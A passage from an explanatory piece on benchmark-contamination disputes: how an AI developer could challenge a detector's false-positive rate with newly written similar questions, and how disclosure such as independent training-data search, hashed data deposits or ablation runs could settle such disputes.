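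The developer's second possible response is to challenge the false-positive rate by running the detector on unseen examples that closely resemble the disputed ones. The developer can find such examples without knowing how the detector works. In the trial that Rezaei and Liu imagine, the judge dismisses the case if the detector flags these examples far more often than the evaluator reported. Rezaei and Liu compare this to a problem in firearms testing, where examiners had to match ammunition to a set of guns that always included the right one. When other researchers removed that guarantee, the false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5%.

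For a benchmark, the developer could commission new questions on the same narrow topic as the disputed one. If the detector flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio for a flag would fall from 10 to 2, as in the textbook example. This assumes that the disputed question is as typical of the topic as the new ones.

The new questions have to be written independently of the disputed one, because a model exposed to that question could also score higher on rewordings of it. Even after a successful challenge, there may be evidence that the model trained on something similar. Rezaei and Liu conclude that current detectors are better at identifying a memorised group of examples than the exact example within it. Identifying the group could be enough for a maintainer who wants to replace all the similar questions.

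### What a developer could disclose

The developer could settle most disputes by letting an independent party search the complete training data. If the search finds the benchmark item, nobody needs a likelihood ratio for exposure. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), the standard on interpretation, does not apply when the observations answer the question directly. If the search finds nothing, the developer should disclose how the search handled rewordings and translations, and how many known examples it missed.

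The searcher also has to know that the data is complete. A developer could make this possible by depositing a hash of the data, in training order, with an independent party before releasing the model. Any later change to the files would change the hash. This would also prevent most tampering with training logs, because the developer would have to forge them before knowing which question someone would dispute.

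A developer that can't open its data could still publish its sources, crawl dates and filtering records. These would mainly change the base rate. If the dispute is about the score, the most useful disclosure is a comparison between the released model and a version trained without the benchmark material. Repeating only the last stage of training would take much less compute than retraining from scratch, and would be enough if the material entered at that stage.
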